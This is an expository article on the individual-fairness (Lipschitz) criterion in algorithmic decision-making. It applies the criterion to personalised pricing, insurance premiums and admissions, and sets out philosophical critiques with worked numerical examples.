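The FTC takes no position on whether some personalised prices would be unfair even with full disclosure. Disclosure does not limit how much prices can differ between similar customers. A hotel could tell one guest that her room costs $300 because of her past bookings, while charging a very similar guest $150. The first guest could then book elsewhere, but this would help her only if another hotel offered a better price.

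A ban on personal data comes closer to the strictest α-fair rule, where α is zero, because a seller that knows nothing about its customers cannot personalise its prices. But under the ban, prices may still vary with supply and demand, so identical customers can pay different amounts an hour apart, and the exemptions allow large discounts for selected groups. The ban also applies to small, gradual price differences that an α-fair rule with α above zero would permit.

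An outsider may also find it easier to detect violations of an α-fair rule than of a ban on personal data. To enforce the ban, the city may have to find out what information a seller's software used. To check an α-fair rule, an auditor could request the same product from two accounts and compare the prices, once α and the metric were published. Reporters already run similar tests. Smalley describes how a San Francisco news outlet changed a web browser's location and found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. Under a metric that gives a traveller's home city no weight, any such gap would be a violation, and the auditor would not need to know why the website charged more.

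## Insurance premiums and expected risk

An insurer estimates what each customer will cost, whereas a shop that personalises its prices estimates what each customer will pay. Insurance therefore seems to come with its own similarity metric. Two policyholders are similar if their expected claims are similar, and their premiums should differ by no more than their expected claims do.

US insurance law already contains a rule similar to individual fairness, the common ban on "unfairly discriminatory" rates. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compares the two. Under a principle of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the future costs of an individual risk. In 2014 Maryland became the first state to forbid insurers from adjusting premiums according to customers' price sensitivity, and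 seventeen other states followed.

A premium equal to expected claims satisfies the Lipschitz condition with a constant of one, and so does a single premium for everyone. Actuarial fairness is stricter because it requires each premium to match expected claims, so a riskier driver must pay more.

### Medical similarity or predicted claims

Dwork and colleagues discussed insurance in 2011, after The Wall Street Journal reported that life insurers were experimenting with online tracking data. Food purchases and exercise habits correlate with certain diseases, so the data could indicate risk faster and more cheaply than blood and urine tests. The insurers and the consulting firm Deloitte said the data would be used only to speed up applications from people who looked like good risks, and that everyone else would go through the usual assessment.

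Dwork and colleagues suggested a metric based on medical similarity, perhaps drawn from the AALIM cardiology system, so that similar patients would receive similar policies. However, medically similar people can have different predicted claims. If two people have the same heart condition but buy different food, a purely medical metric puts them at distance zero, while a model trained on shopping data may predict different claims. A metric based on those predictions would then permit different premiums.

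Nobody can observe an individual's expected claims, since a driver without an accident this year may have been lucky. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, treat a person's true risk as purely conceptual. The insurer can estimate only the average claims of people with the same recorded features. If it uses the same estimate to set premiums and to measure how similar customers are, its premiums will always satisfy the Lipschitz condition, even if the estimate is poor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that actuarial fairness is the wrong test for premiums and argues for a group criterion instead.

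### Comparing models on motor insurance

Boonen and colleagues tested several pricing models on two motor insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. One contains 100,000 third-party liability policies, for which they predicted claims for material damage. The other contains 17,001 French policies with claims from 2003 and 2004. They built most models in two versions, one using a generalised linear model (GLM), the traditional actuarial formula, and one using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The models treat gender as follows:

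- Best estimate: uses every feature, including gender.
- Unaware: leaves gender out.
- Orthogonal: removes from each other feature the part that gender predicts.
- Discrimination-free: predicts each driver's claims once as a woman and once as a man, then averages the two in proportion to the numbers of women and men.
- Barycentre: shifts the predictions so that women and men have the same distribution of premiums.
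- Synthetic control: trains on the average of each driver's actual claims and the claims of comparable drivers of the other gender.
- Combined: merges the orthogonal and synthetic control models through a small neural network.

They also tested a separate neural network designed only for counterfactual fairness.

To measure individual fairness, they found each driver's nearest neighbour, the person with the most similar features apart from gender, and calculated

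|difference in predicted premiums| / Gower distance.

They reported the 95th percentile of this ratio and called it a local Lipschitz constant. Gower distance scales the difference in each feature to between 0 and 1 and takes the average. It divides the difference in a numeric feature by that feature's range, and counts a categorical feature as 0 if the values match and 1 otherwise.

Suppose an insurer records four features. Two drivers have the same region and no-claims discount. Their ages differ by 3 years out of a range of 60, and the values of their cars by €2,500 out of a range of €50,000. The scaled differences are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.025. If the drivers' predicted premiums differ by €35, the ratio of the premium difference to the distance is 1,400.

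These are the XGBoost results for the larger dataset. The fourth column gives the median difference between the predictions for women and for similar men.

| Model | Prediction error (root mean square) | Women's average premium divided by men's | Women minus similar men | Nearest-neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 459.10 | 0.74 | −19.96 | 1,397.6 |
| Unaware | 462.37 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1,399.9 |
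| Orthogonal | 465.78 | 0.95 | −6.17 | 1,391.3 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1,362.8 |
| Barycentre | 461.32 | 0.89 | 4.82 | 1,367.6 |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1,316.1 |
| Combined | 462.71 | 0.94 | −1.04 | 1,272.5 |

Removing gender nearly eliminated the gap between women and similar men. Boonen and colleagues argue that a model without gender reconstructs it from proxies, which makes its predictions jump between similar drivers, but here the nearest-neighbour measure rose by only 0.2%.

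The combined model lowered the measure by 9% compared with the best estimate, but its prediction error was 0.8% higher. Most of that extra error also appears in the unaware model. Compared with the unaware model, the combined model had a 9% lower measure and only 0.07% more error.

#### What the nearest-neighbour measure misses

These figures show that the combined model's predictions usually change less sharply between close neighbours, but not that the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. That condition applies to every pair of drivers, and 100,000 drivers form about five billion pairs. The measure uses at most one pair per driver and ignores the 5% of drivers with the highest ratios.

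Suppose four drivers differ in a single feature, with values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.06, and pay premiums of €300, €300, €500 and €500. Every driver pays the same as their nearest neighbour, so the measure is zero. But the middle two are 0.04 apart and their premiums differ by €200, so the ratio of premium difference to distance is 5,000.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes the local Lipschitz condition as a workable compromise. It requires the Lipschitz condition to hold only within some neighbourhood of each person. In a finite dataset of distinct people, a small enough neighbourhood contains just one person, so any set of premiums satisfies the local condition. An auditor therefore must set the size of the neighbourhood in advance.

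The choice of distance matters too. Boonen and colleagues suggest expected claims as a natural metric, but they used Gower distance, which in its usual form gives every feature equal weight. In the smaller dataset, a different payment frequency counts as much as the gap between the best and worst no-claims records. A man and a woman with identical records are at distance zero, so the ratio is undefined for the pair most useful for detecting direct discrimination.

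An insurer can score better on individual fairness, as on other fairness measures, by making premiums less responsive to risk. Boonen and colleagues built the combined model by searching for good compromises between accuracy and fairness. With XGBoost, the search also found a model that apparently charged everyone the same premium. It scored almost perfectly on all three kinds of fairness and very badly on accuracy. They chose their final model by weighting accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness at 30% each and counterfactual fairness at 10%, so other weights could have favoured a different model.

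GLMs generally did better than XGBoost on the nearest-neighbour measure because their predictions are smoother. But *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models* (Israni, Daly and colleagues, 2026), which also used two motor datasets, found that a GLM did significantly worse than machine-learning models on most of its measures of accuracy and discrimination. Smoothness is not in itself evidence of fairness. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) penalises sharp bends in its premium curves with a technique that actuaries were already using in the 1920s, but this penalty would not stop a premium from rising smoothly with a proxy for race.

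### When the risk estimate contains a proxy

Using expected claims as the metric would solve the problem of irrelevant features, but the test would then depend on the risk model. Suppose drivers in group A cost an insurer €600 a year on average and drivers in group B cost €400, wherever they live. Group A makes up 80% of drivers in the north of a city and 20% in the south, and the two areas have equal populations. An insurer that does not record group membership would estimate claims of €560 a year per driver in the north and €440 in the south.

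| Driver | True expected claims | Premium based on area | Discrimination-free premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | €600 | €560 | €500 |
| Group B, north | €400 | €560 | €500 |
| Group A, south | €600 | €440 | €500 |
| Group B, south | €400 | €440 | €500 |

The premiums in the third column differ by exactly as much as the insurer's estimates, so they satisfy the Lipschitz condition. But the premiums of two group B drivers with the same true risk can differ by €120 depending on who their neighbours are. Area has no effect on claims here and serves only as a proxy for group.

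Past discrimination can enter in the same way. If heavier policing inflates the risk estimates for one neighbourhood, as in the earlier example of arrest records, premiums based on those estimates will also be inflated and will still pass the test. Boonen and colleagues report that regulators in Washington State have moved to restrict credit-based insurance scores, which may act as proxies for race and socioeconomic status.

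A regulator can look for proxies by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the effects of other features change. In the example, the effect of living in the north would fall from €120 to zero. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) finds this logic in a 2023 draft Colorado regulation and notes that the FTC applied it to credit-based insurance scores in 2007.

The discrimination-free premium in the last column removes the proxy effect by averaging the predictions for both groups. The insurer needs data on group membership to calculate it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls this an apparent paradox and offers a neural network that can be trained even when some policyholders' protected data are missing. Insurers often have no data on race at all. Auditors may then infer it from other information,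 but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that this can distort their findings.

### The actuarial reply

Many actuaries would object to the €500 premium because it creates a cross-subsidy. Drivers in the south pay €60 more than their area's average claims, and drivers in the north pay €60 less. If a competitor offers €440 in the south and a random half of the drivers there switch, the first insurer's remaining customers cost €520 each on average. The insurer must then raise its premium, which gives more southern drivers a reason to leave, a process economists call adverse selection. Premiums based on risk avoid this and also reward people for reducing their risk.

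Boonen and colleagues looked for cross-subsidies by comparing each model's premiums with the best estimate. On the larger dataset, several of the fairer XGBoost models charged young women more and young men less than their predicted costs. On the smaller dataset, most transfers ran from younger to older policyholders of the same gender. Compared with the unaware model, the alternative GLMs gave lower premiums mainly to lower-risk customers, while the alternative XGBoost models tended to give them to higher-risk customers. This suggests a danger of adverse selection, although the researchers did not observe customers switching insurers.

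Supporters of solidarity reply that sharing costs is part of the purpose of insurance, especially when people are not to blame for their risk. Some countries require insurers to spread costs in this way. Australian private health insurers, for example, may not vary premiums by age, health or claims history.

Denuit and colleagues propose guarding against hidden subsidies by testing calibration within each group. Among people who pay the same premium, each group's average claims should equal that premium. The area-based premiums fail this test because northern drivers all pay €560, while their average claims are €600 in group A and €400 in group B. To pass, the insurer would generally have to use group membership to set premiums. Denuit and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for sensitive features that insurers may legally use.

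### The European ban on rating by gender

European Union law bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even when sex predicts claims. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) prohibited differences in individuals' premiums and benefits that resulted from using sex in calculations. It let member states keep proportionate differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in the Test-Achats case on 1 March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. In an article on the ruling, Margarida Lima Rego called it a sharp turn from the traditional view that insurers could use almost any criterion with actuarial support.

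Denuit and colleagues read the ban as a form of individual fairness, because a man and a woman who are otherwise identical must pay the same. In effect, the law sets the distance between them to zero. A distance of zero can conflict with a metric based on expected claims, as in this example with equal numbers of each kind of driver.

| Driver | Expected claims | Premium without gender |
|---|---|---|
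| Young man | €600 | €500 |
| Young woman | €400 | €500 |
| Older man | €400 | €350 |
| Older woman | €300 | €350 |

The young woman and the older man have the same expected claims, but she pays €150 more. If the regulator also required equal premiums for equal risk, these two would have to pay the same. Since the young man must pay the same as the young woman, and the older woman the same as the older man, all four would pay €425, and the insurer could no longer charge by age either. A regulator who wants premiums to vary with risk has to decide whether the risk estimate may include gender.

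The Court also started from the principle that "comparable situations must not be treated differently". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the legislature had found the situations of men and women comparable. The ruling did not affect the use of age or disability, and the Commission regarded people of different ages as not comparable for life insurance. Similarity here is partly a legal judgement, which insurers cannot overturn with claims data.

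The ban does not cover every feature correlated with gender. The guidelines permit true risk factors, such as engine size in motor insurance, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. They rule out a driver's height or weight, which would serve only as a proxy for gender. Insurers may also continue to collect gender data for internal pricing, reserves and reinsurance, as long as individual premiums do not differ as a result. Insurers could use these data to check for proxies, but Boonen and colleagues report that many EU insurers have stopped collecting them.

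### Limiting differences without eliminating them

In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose a compromise between full risk pricing and equal premiums. Among people who are identical except for a sensitive attribute, the lowest premium must be at least a fraction α of the highest. The α-fair rule for retail prices has a similar name but limits the difference between prices rather than their ratio. Each group of otherwise identical people must also pay enough to cover its own expected claims. Among the premiums that meet both requirements, the method picks those that best predict claims.

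If two equally large groups have expected claims of €600 and €400, the method gives these premiums:

| α | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 or less | €600 | €400 |
| 0.8 | €561 | €449 |
| 0.9 | €530 | €477 |
| 1 | €500 | €500 |

With α at 0.8, the average premium is about €505, slightly more than average claims. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a riskier group never pays less than a safer one in the same risk class.

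The loss of accuracy depends on the data. On one set of simulated claims, the mean squared error rose from 1,659 to 12,798 as α went from 0.01 to 0.99. On US health insurance data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the error stayed at 10.4 up to an α of 0.6, then rose to 10.7 at 0.8 and 17.0 at 0.99. Expected costs for men and women were probably close enough that the looser limits rarely constrained premiums.

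The rule is much narrower than the Lipschitz condition, because it doesn't limit the difference in premiums between people who differ in even one permitted feature. A 40-year-old and a 41-year-old could pay very different premiums. Any α below 1 also allows premiums to depend on the sensitive attribute, so an EU insurer could not use such a value when that attribute is gender.

In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) aim to charge similar prices to customers with similar permitted features. Their method reweights possible losses so that a small change in the protected attribute no longer affects the premium, while changing the original probabilities as little as possible. To avoid cross-subsidies, it leaves the average loss for each combination of permitted features unchanged. A premium equal to average claims would therefore stay the same, and the drivers in the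 earlier example would still pay €560 in the north and €440 in the south. The method affects only premiums that also reflect other aspects of risk, such as the chance of very large claims.

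## Whether similar treatment is enough for fairness

An insurer that charges everyone the same premium satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and so does a lender that refuses everyone. Both are fair if treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness, but they may be unfair if fairness requires more. Dwork and colleagues presented the principle of similar treatment as capturing fairness, and many computer scientists have adopted it.

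Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argued that the condition cannot define fairness and should not be used as the only test of it. He objected to the definition because a procedure can treat similar people alike and still wrong them all, and because nobody can judge who is similar without already having a view about what is fair. He also argued that the people who judge similarity may share the same biases, which is a problem only for how the condition is used. Finally, some moral values may have no common scale, which would leave some tasks without a metric.

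### Rejecting everyone

Fleisher imagined a university whose software recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar applicants get the same answer because everyone does, yet those who could have succeeded at college have good reason to complain. In another case, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending make its scores individually fair, then raise every score by the same large amount. The scores are still individually fair because the gaps between them haven't changed, but every defendant now looks more dangerous than the evidence supports.

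A defender can reply that Dwork and colleagues always paired the condition with an objective. *Effort-aware Fairness* describes the condition as a constraint in an optimisation problem, and in the Fairness LP the decision-maker minimises its own loss subject to that constraint. A university that wants good students would lose by turning everyone away. Räz likewise pointed out that rejecting everyone works very badly for anyone who needs accurate predictions and has places to fill.

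But the loss function measures the decision-maker's interests, not the applicants', and the fairness constraint can itself make rejecting everyone the best choice. In a variation on the earlier example of three loan applicants, the distances are still 0.1 (A and B), 0.3 (B and C) and 0.4 (A and C), and approving B or C still loses the lender 1, but approving A earns 1.5 instead of 3.

| Rule | A | B | C | Expected earnings |
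|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Total variation distance | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Relative distance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Under relative distance, B's chance of a loan must be at least 0.90 times A's, and C's at least 0.67 times A's. If A's chance is p, the lender expects to earn 1.5p from A and lose at least 1.57p on B and C. The lender therefore does best by refusing all three, including A, who would have received a loan without the fairness rule.

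The loss function may not prevent inflated risk scores either. A company that sells such scores may expect more blame for underestimating a defendant's risk than for overestimating it, and would then gain from exaggerating.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) rules out rejecting everyone by requiring a procedure to use every possible decision at least once. It also requires the distance between any two people's decisions to be close to the distance between the people. The Lipschitz condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, while this requirement also sets a lower one, so a university can't give very strong and very weak applicants the same answer. It still permits the inflated risk scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the distances between them unchanged.

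#### Unfair or merely unjust

Another reply is that the rejected applicants were treated unjustly but not unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Joel Feinberg's distinction between what people are due in comparison with others and what they are due regardless of how others fare. Some scholars reserve "fairness" for the first. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) also argues that fairness notions should rest on comparisons.

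Fleisher answered that if a university rejected everyone for no reason, an applicant who called the decision unfair would seem to be right. On some influential accounts, fairness requires treatment that the decision-maker can justify to the person affected, and the university couldn't justify these rejections. He added that a concept of fairness that permits such decisions would be less useful for making machine learning ethical. Perry (2023) argues in *Precedent and Fairness* that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly.

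The dispute is partly about what the word "fairness" means, and a regulator needs a further test either way. A calibration test would detect the inflated risk scores, because fewer than 60% of the defendants with a score of 60% would reoffend.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses maxmin fairness, an alternative that needs no similarity metric. The decision-maker holds a lottery over the feasible solutions, such as the possible lists of students to admit. The lottery is maxmin-fair if nobody's chance of a good outcome can rise without lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. Rejecting everyone fails this test whenever there are places to fill. But if there are two places and any two of four applicants could fill them, maxmin fairness gives all four a 50% chance, however different their abilities. A university that wants ability to matter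 has to include it in the definition of a feasible list.

### Biases that arbiters share

If arbiters make random mistakes about similarity, a regulator can largely cancel them out by averaging many answers. Fleisher objects that people also make the same mistakes as one another, often without noticing, and especially about race and gender.

Suppose the true distance between two applicants from different groups is 0.10. Each arbiter's estimate has a random error of about 0.20, and all of the arbiters add 0.15 whenever the applicants come from different groups. With 100 arbiters, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.02, but the average is still about 0.25. A lender could then let the applicants' chances of getting a loan differ by 25 percentage points instead of 10, and adding more arbiters would not remove the extra 15.

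Fleisher knew of no research on learning the metric that explicitly addressed implicit bias, although Ilvento had already warned about it and suggested checking some judgements with the sensitive details removed. Fleisher recommended adding group criteria, which can reveal patterns that no single judgement shows. In this example, the shared bias adds 0.15 to the earthmover distance between the groups. A regulator could see that the distance was large, but not how much of it came from bias.

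This objection doesn't show that the definition is wrong, since biased judges can misapply a correct rule. It also applies to moral reasoning in general. Philosophers usually respond by checking their intuitions about cases against general principles and revising whichever seems less secure, a method called reflective equilibrium.

### Deciding what counts as similar

Fleisher compared two universities that use software to find applicants who will succeed. At one, the admissions committee admitted white applicants at higher rates in the past, and the software learns this preference from those decisions. The preference also makes its predictions of success more accurate, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university practises affirmative action, and its software learns to treat a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 much like a white applicant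 with 1400. Each university's software treats similar applicants similarly under some metric that takes race into account. Most people would see a large moral difference between the two universities, but similarity does not explain it.

Philosophers and lawyers have long criticised the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* notes that many thinkers have found it empty until someone says which likenesses are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Its maker judged fairness by whether Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have been labelled high-risk. Both sides could say they wanted like cases treated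 alike, but one compared defendants with the same score and the other compared defendants who did not reoffend.

The usual reply is that publishing the metric makes the moral judgement visible, so people can dispute it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) connects this to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people agree on rules before the rules apply to them. If everyone affected has accepted the metric, they have at least some reason to accept the decisions that follow from it. Cerbone thought that without such a process the definition seems circular, because someone must already have decided which similarities matter.

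Publishing the metric would help in Fleisher's example, because the discriminatory university would have to announce that it counts race against Black applicants, who could then object. But the software would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so their objection would have to appeal to some other idea of fairness. The reply shows that the framework is useful, but it doesn't show that the framework defines fairness. Fleisher accepted that a metric could usefully combine many moral judgements and expose decisions that conflict with them.

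In *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), users first declare explicitly which attributes are relevant to a decision and which are not. Individual fairness then requires similar treatment for people whose relevant attributes are nearly equal, and group fairness requires similar treatment for groups that differ in an irrelevant attribute. A decision-maker can therefore apply both, but someone still has to judge which attributes are relevant.

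*Proceed with Caution* doubts that any formal model can capture which cases are relevantly similar, because the judgement requires a kind of deliberation only humans can do. It argues that people who rely on software should make these judgements themselves and gather more information when they are unsure. That would be practical for a judge with one case, but not for a bank comparing millions of customers.

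### Values without a common scale

A metric has to express every relevant difference as a single number, but some philosophers believe that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. The usual test is insensitivity to sweetening, which means that slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. In Fleisher's example, Adele can't decide between a job at a charity and one as an assistant professor. If she valued the jobs exactly equally, an extra $20 for the professorship would settle the matter. It seems reasonable for her to remain undecided, so the jobs were not exactly equal, even though neither was better.

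He then applied the test to college admissions. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't choose between them, and it still can't after Claire retakes the SAT and scores 1320. Let Alice be an ideal applicant. Fleisher reasoned as follows:

1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so they are equally far from Alice.
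2. It can't choose between Bridget and the improved Claire either, so they are also equally far from Alice.
3. Claire before and after the retake must therefore be at the same distance from Alice.
4. But the higher score clearly brings Claire closer to Alice, which is a contradiction.

The weak point in Fleisher's argument is the assumption that indecision means equal distance. Adele's case was supposed to show that people can be undecided between options that are not equal. A regulator could consistently place Bridget and Claire each at 0.30 from Alice and the improved Claire at 0.29, and the Lipschitz condition would not require the committee to prefer Claire. But there is no reason to choose 0.30 for Bridget over 0.25 or 0.35. The argument therefore suggests that some distances will be arbitrary, but it does not show that a metric is impossible.

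A cautious regulator might calculate each distance under every reasonable weighting of the values and use the smallest result. Suppose Claire scores 0.8 for academic strength and 0.3 for contribution to the community, Bridget scores the reverse, and any weight from 40% to 60% on academic strength is reasonable. With equal weights, their totals are the same, so the smallest distance between them is zero. If the retake raises Claire's academic strength to 0.82, their totals match at a weight of about 49%, and the smallest distance is still zero. Bridget's chance must then equal Claire's both before and after the retake, so the extra 20 points can't improve Claire's chance. Fleisher saw a similar drawback in replacing the metric with a rough ranking, which would have to treat Bridget as tied with Claire at either score.

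The seriousness of this problem depends on the task. A lender that cares only about repayment can compare applicants on a single scale, their probability of repayment, but admissions committees want academic success, diversity and a good community at once. Fleisher notes that group criteria avoid the problem because they require only people's group membership and outcomes. Sahlgren and Laitinen examine three philosophical accounts of comparability and commensurability and the difficulties they create for fair machine learning.

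### Manipulating the features and the metric

A decision-maker can follow a fairness rule and still distort the result, much as politicians do when they gerrymander an election by redrawing districts. Dwork and colleagues showed this for equal group rates, and Räz later proved it for individual fairness.

A decision rule can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still be unfair, depending on the features and metric chosen. Suppose four equally qualified people apply for a job, and the employer includes their application numbers among the features. If the metric counts differences in those numbers, the employer can treat the applicants differently without violating the condition.

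| Application number | Group | Qualifications | Chance of an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | Excellent | 100% |
| 2 | Majority | Excellent | 100% |
| 3 | Minority | Excellent | 0% |
| 4 | Minority | Excellent | 0% |

The employer uses the discrete metric, which puts two records at distance 0 if identical and 1 otherwise. No two applicants have the same number, so they are all at distance 1 from one another. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so no difference in treatment can break the Lipschitz condition. Räz's theorem covers any features that identify each person uniquely, such as fingerprints or a photograph, and any outcome distance that never exceeds 1. Relative distance has no such maximum, so the employer would fail the test under that measure.

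The flaw in a metric based on application numbers is easy to see, but a metric that gives a lot of weight to details few people share, such as a home address, can have a milder form of the same flaw. Setting every distance to zero causes the opposite problem, because everyone must then receive the same treatment.

Räz also considered tying the metric to the facts. His condition of "absolute individual fairness" requires that people with the same true chance of an outcome, such as repaying a loan, receive the same prediction. But in detailed data, very few people have exactly the same chance, so the condition rules out little.

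#### Reversing the order of scores

A good metric does not prevent every manipulation. In the earlier example from Räz, scores moved without any gap increasing, and he proved that a decision-maker can also put weak candidates ahead of strong ones. A folding map reverses the order of scores within a chosen range, here 0.5 to 0.7, lowers all higher scores by twice the width of that range, and leaves lower scores unchanged.

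| Group | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Minority | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Minority | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No two people's scores are further apart than before, so scores that were individually fair remain so. But the best minority candidate now comes last, and the weakest minority candidate ties for first with the best majority candidate. An employer that hired the two top scorers could set up the kind of self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. In this example, both groups' average scores fall by 0.2, so comparing the averages would not reveal the manipulation either.

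The trick works only if the groups' scores are concentrated in different ranges, and it makes the scores less accurate. Räz suggested that a fairness rule may also need to preserve the order of candidates, and recommended combining individual and group criteria. A general ban on treating different people alike would be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and people regard this as fair.

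In a 2022 preprint, Räz proposed an ideal he called Leibniz fairness, after the philosopher who wrote about the best of all possible worlds. Under this ideal, someone would weigh every moral and factual consideration and then specify each person's chances directly. This leaves nothing to manipulate, but it provides no formula, and the whole process has to be repeated whenever a new person applies. Räz intended it as a standard for judging more practical rules.

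### The qualities that matter and the data that represent them

Friedler and colleagues distinguished the qualities a decision-maker wants to base a decision on from the features it can observe. A college may want applicants with grit and intelligence, but it sees only their scores on a questionnaire and a test. They called the true qualities the construct space, the recorded features the observed space, and the possible outcomes the decision space. Fairness requires people with similar true qualities to receive similar decisions, but software can only compare their records.

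A decision-maker therefore has to assume something about the relation between the two. Friedler and colleagues described two assumptions:

- What you see is what you get: distances between records are nearly the same as distances between people's true qualities.
- We're all equal: the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large difference between groups in the records comes from the way they were measured.

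Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, measurements closely match people's true qualities, so a procedure that is individually fair on the data is also individually fair in reality, apart from small errors. For example, suppose measurement changes the distance between two people by at most 0.05, and the decision procedure changes it by at most another 0.10. Two people whose true distance is 0.02 then receive decisions at most 0.17 apart. This guarantee disappears if the measurements are distorted for one group. Under the "we're all equal" assumption, that groups have essentially the same true qualities, Friedler and colleagues proved that treating groups equally prevents discrimination even when the records are biased.

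Suppose an applicant from group S scores 0.6 on a test and an applicant from group T scores 0.8. A college is considering giving them admission chances of 60% and 80%, respectively.

| Assumption | True ability in S | True ability in T | Are chances of 60% and 80% fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is accurate | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| The test underrates everyone in S by 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

Equalising the groups' admission rates would correct the error in the second row, but in the first row it would give applicants with different abilities the same chance of admission. A college cannot tell from the test scores alone which row is right. It would need outside evidence, such as the research Friedler and colleagues cited, which suggests that some verbal SAT questions work differently for African American students.

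The assumption of equal groups can also be a moral choice rather than a factual belief. A college might accept that the groups' abilities now differ, attribute the difference to unequal schools, and decide not to hold it against applicants. Friedler and colleagues drew on the economist John Roemer, who thought people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances they were born into. A college that wants to measure potential at birth may therefore need a different rule from one that wants to measure achievement at eighteen.

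Both assumptions can be false, since groups may differ in reality and the test may exaggerate the difference. A similarity metric can also correct for a known bias, as when a college adds points to disadvantaged applicants' scores before comparing them. So Friedler and colleagues' argument is an objection to metrics based on uncorrected records, not to individual fairness itself. Binns similarly traced the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness to different beliefs about why groups differ.

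### Sharp cut-offs

Fleisher allowed that similar treatment might be necessary for fairness in many cases, though not sufficient. Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan's work on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike challenges even its necessity. They also measured likeness as a distance and, according to Fleisher, concluded that the maxim then forbids sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age.

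Suppose a regulator makes the distance between two people proportional to their difference in age, with 15-year-olds and 19-year-olds at distance 1. Two people born a day apart are then about 0.0007 apart. A fixed driving age raises the chance of a licence from zero to 100% overnight, more than 1,400 times the change the Lipschitz condition permits. Under total variation distance, the chance would have to rise gradually over at least four years, for example to 25% at 16, 50% at 17 and 75% at 18. Friedler and colleagues proved a similar result for any choice from a fixed list of decisions. Their proof relies on people who are close together but on opposite sides of a cut-off, so it does not apply if there is a wide gap between the two groups.

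Johnson's view of the maxim that like cases should be decided alike has softened. Johnson (2018), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, called it "always either unhelpful or pernicious". Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, conclude that it is not vacuous, because well-known principles from Aristotle and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin follow from it. But they also find that it determines the outcome of far more cases than people would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

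#### Drawing lots near the line

Dwork and colleagues' framework uses randomisation to give people on either side of a cutoff similar chances. This makes most sense for things that must be rationed anyway, such as university places. A lottery for driving licences would let some 16-year-olds drive while refusing some 18-year-olds, and nobody could plan ahead. If the state instead picked a single minimum age at random for everyone, two people born a day apart could still get opposite results after the draw.

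People also judge a lottery by more than the chances it gives each person. Cerbone describes a thought experiment by Cynthia Dwork in which a court has ten criminal cases and five prison beds. Choosing five of the ten people at random for prison seems unacceptable. Yet people accept a court hearing the cases in random order, sending the first five people to prison and releasing the rest because the prison is full. Each person has a 50% chance of prison either way, so both procedures satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

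A regulator can sometimes reduce the effect of a cut-off by offering intermediate outcomes. New drivers might start with supervised driving, then drive alone by day, and later at night. Each step still has a cut-off, but the difference in treatment between people on either side of it is smaller.

The regulator could also write the legal age into the metric by setting the distance between anyone under seventeen and anyone seventeen or older to 1. A fixed driving age would then satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but only because the regulator had copied the rule into the metric. Any other cut-off could satisfy it the same way, including one the regulator wanted to forbid.

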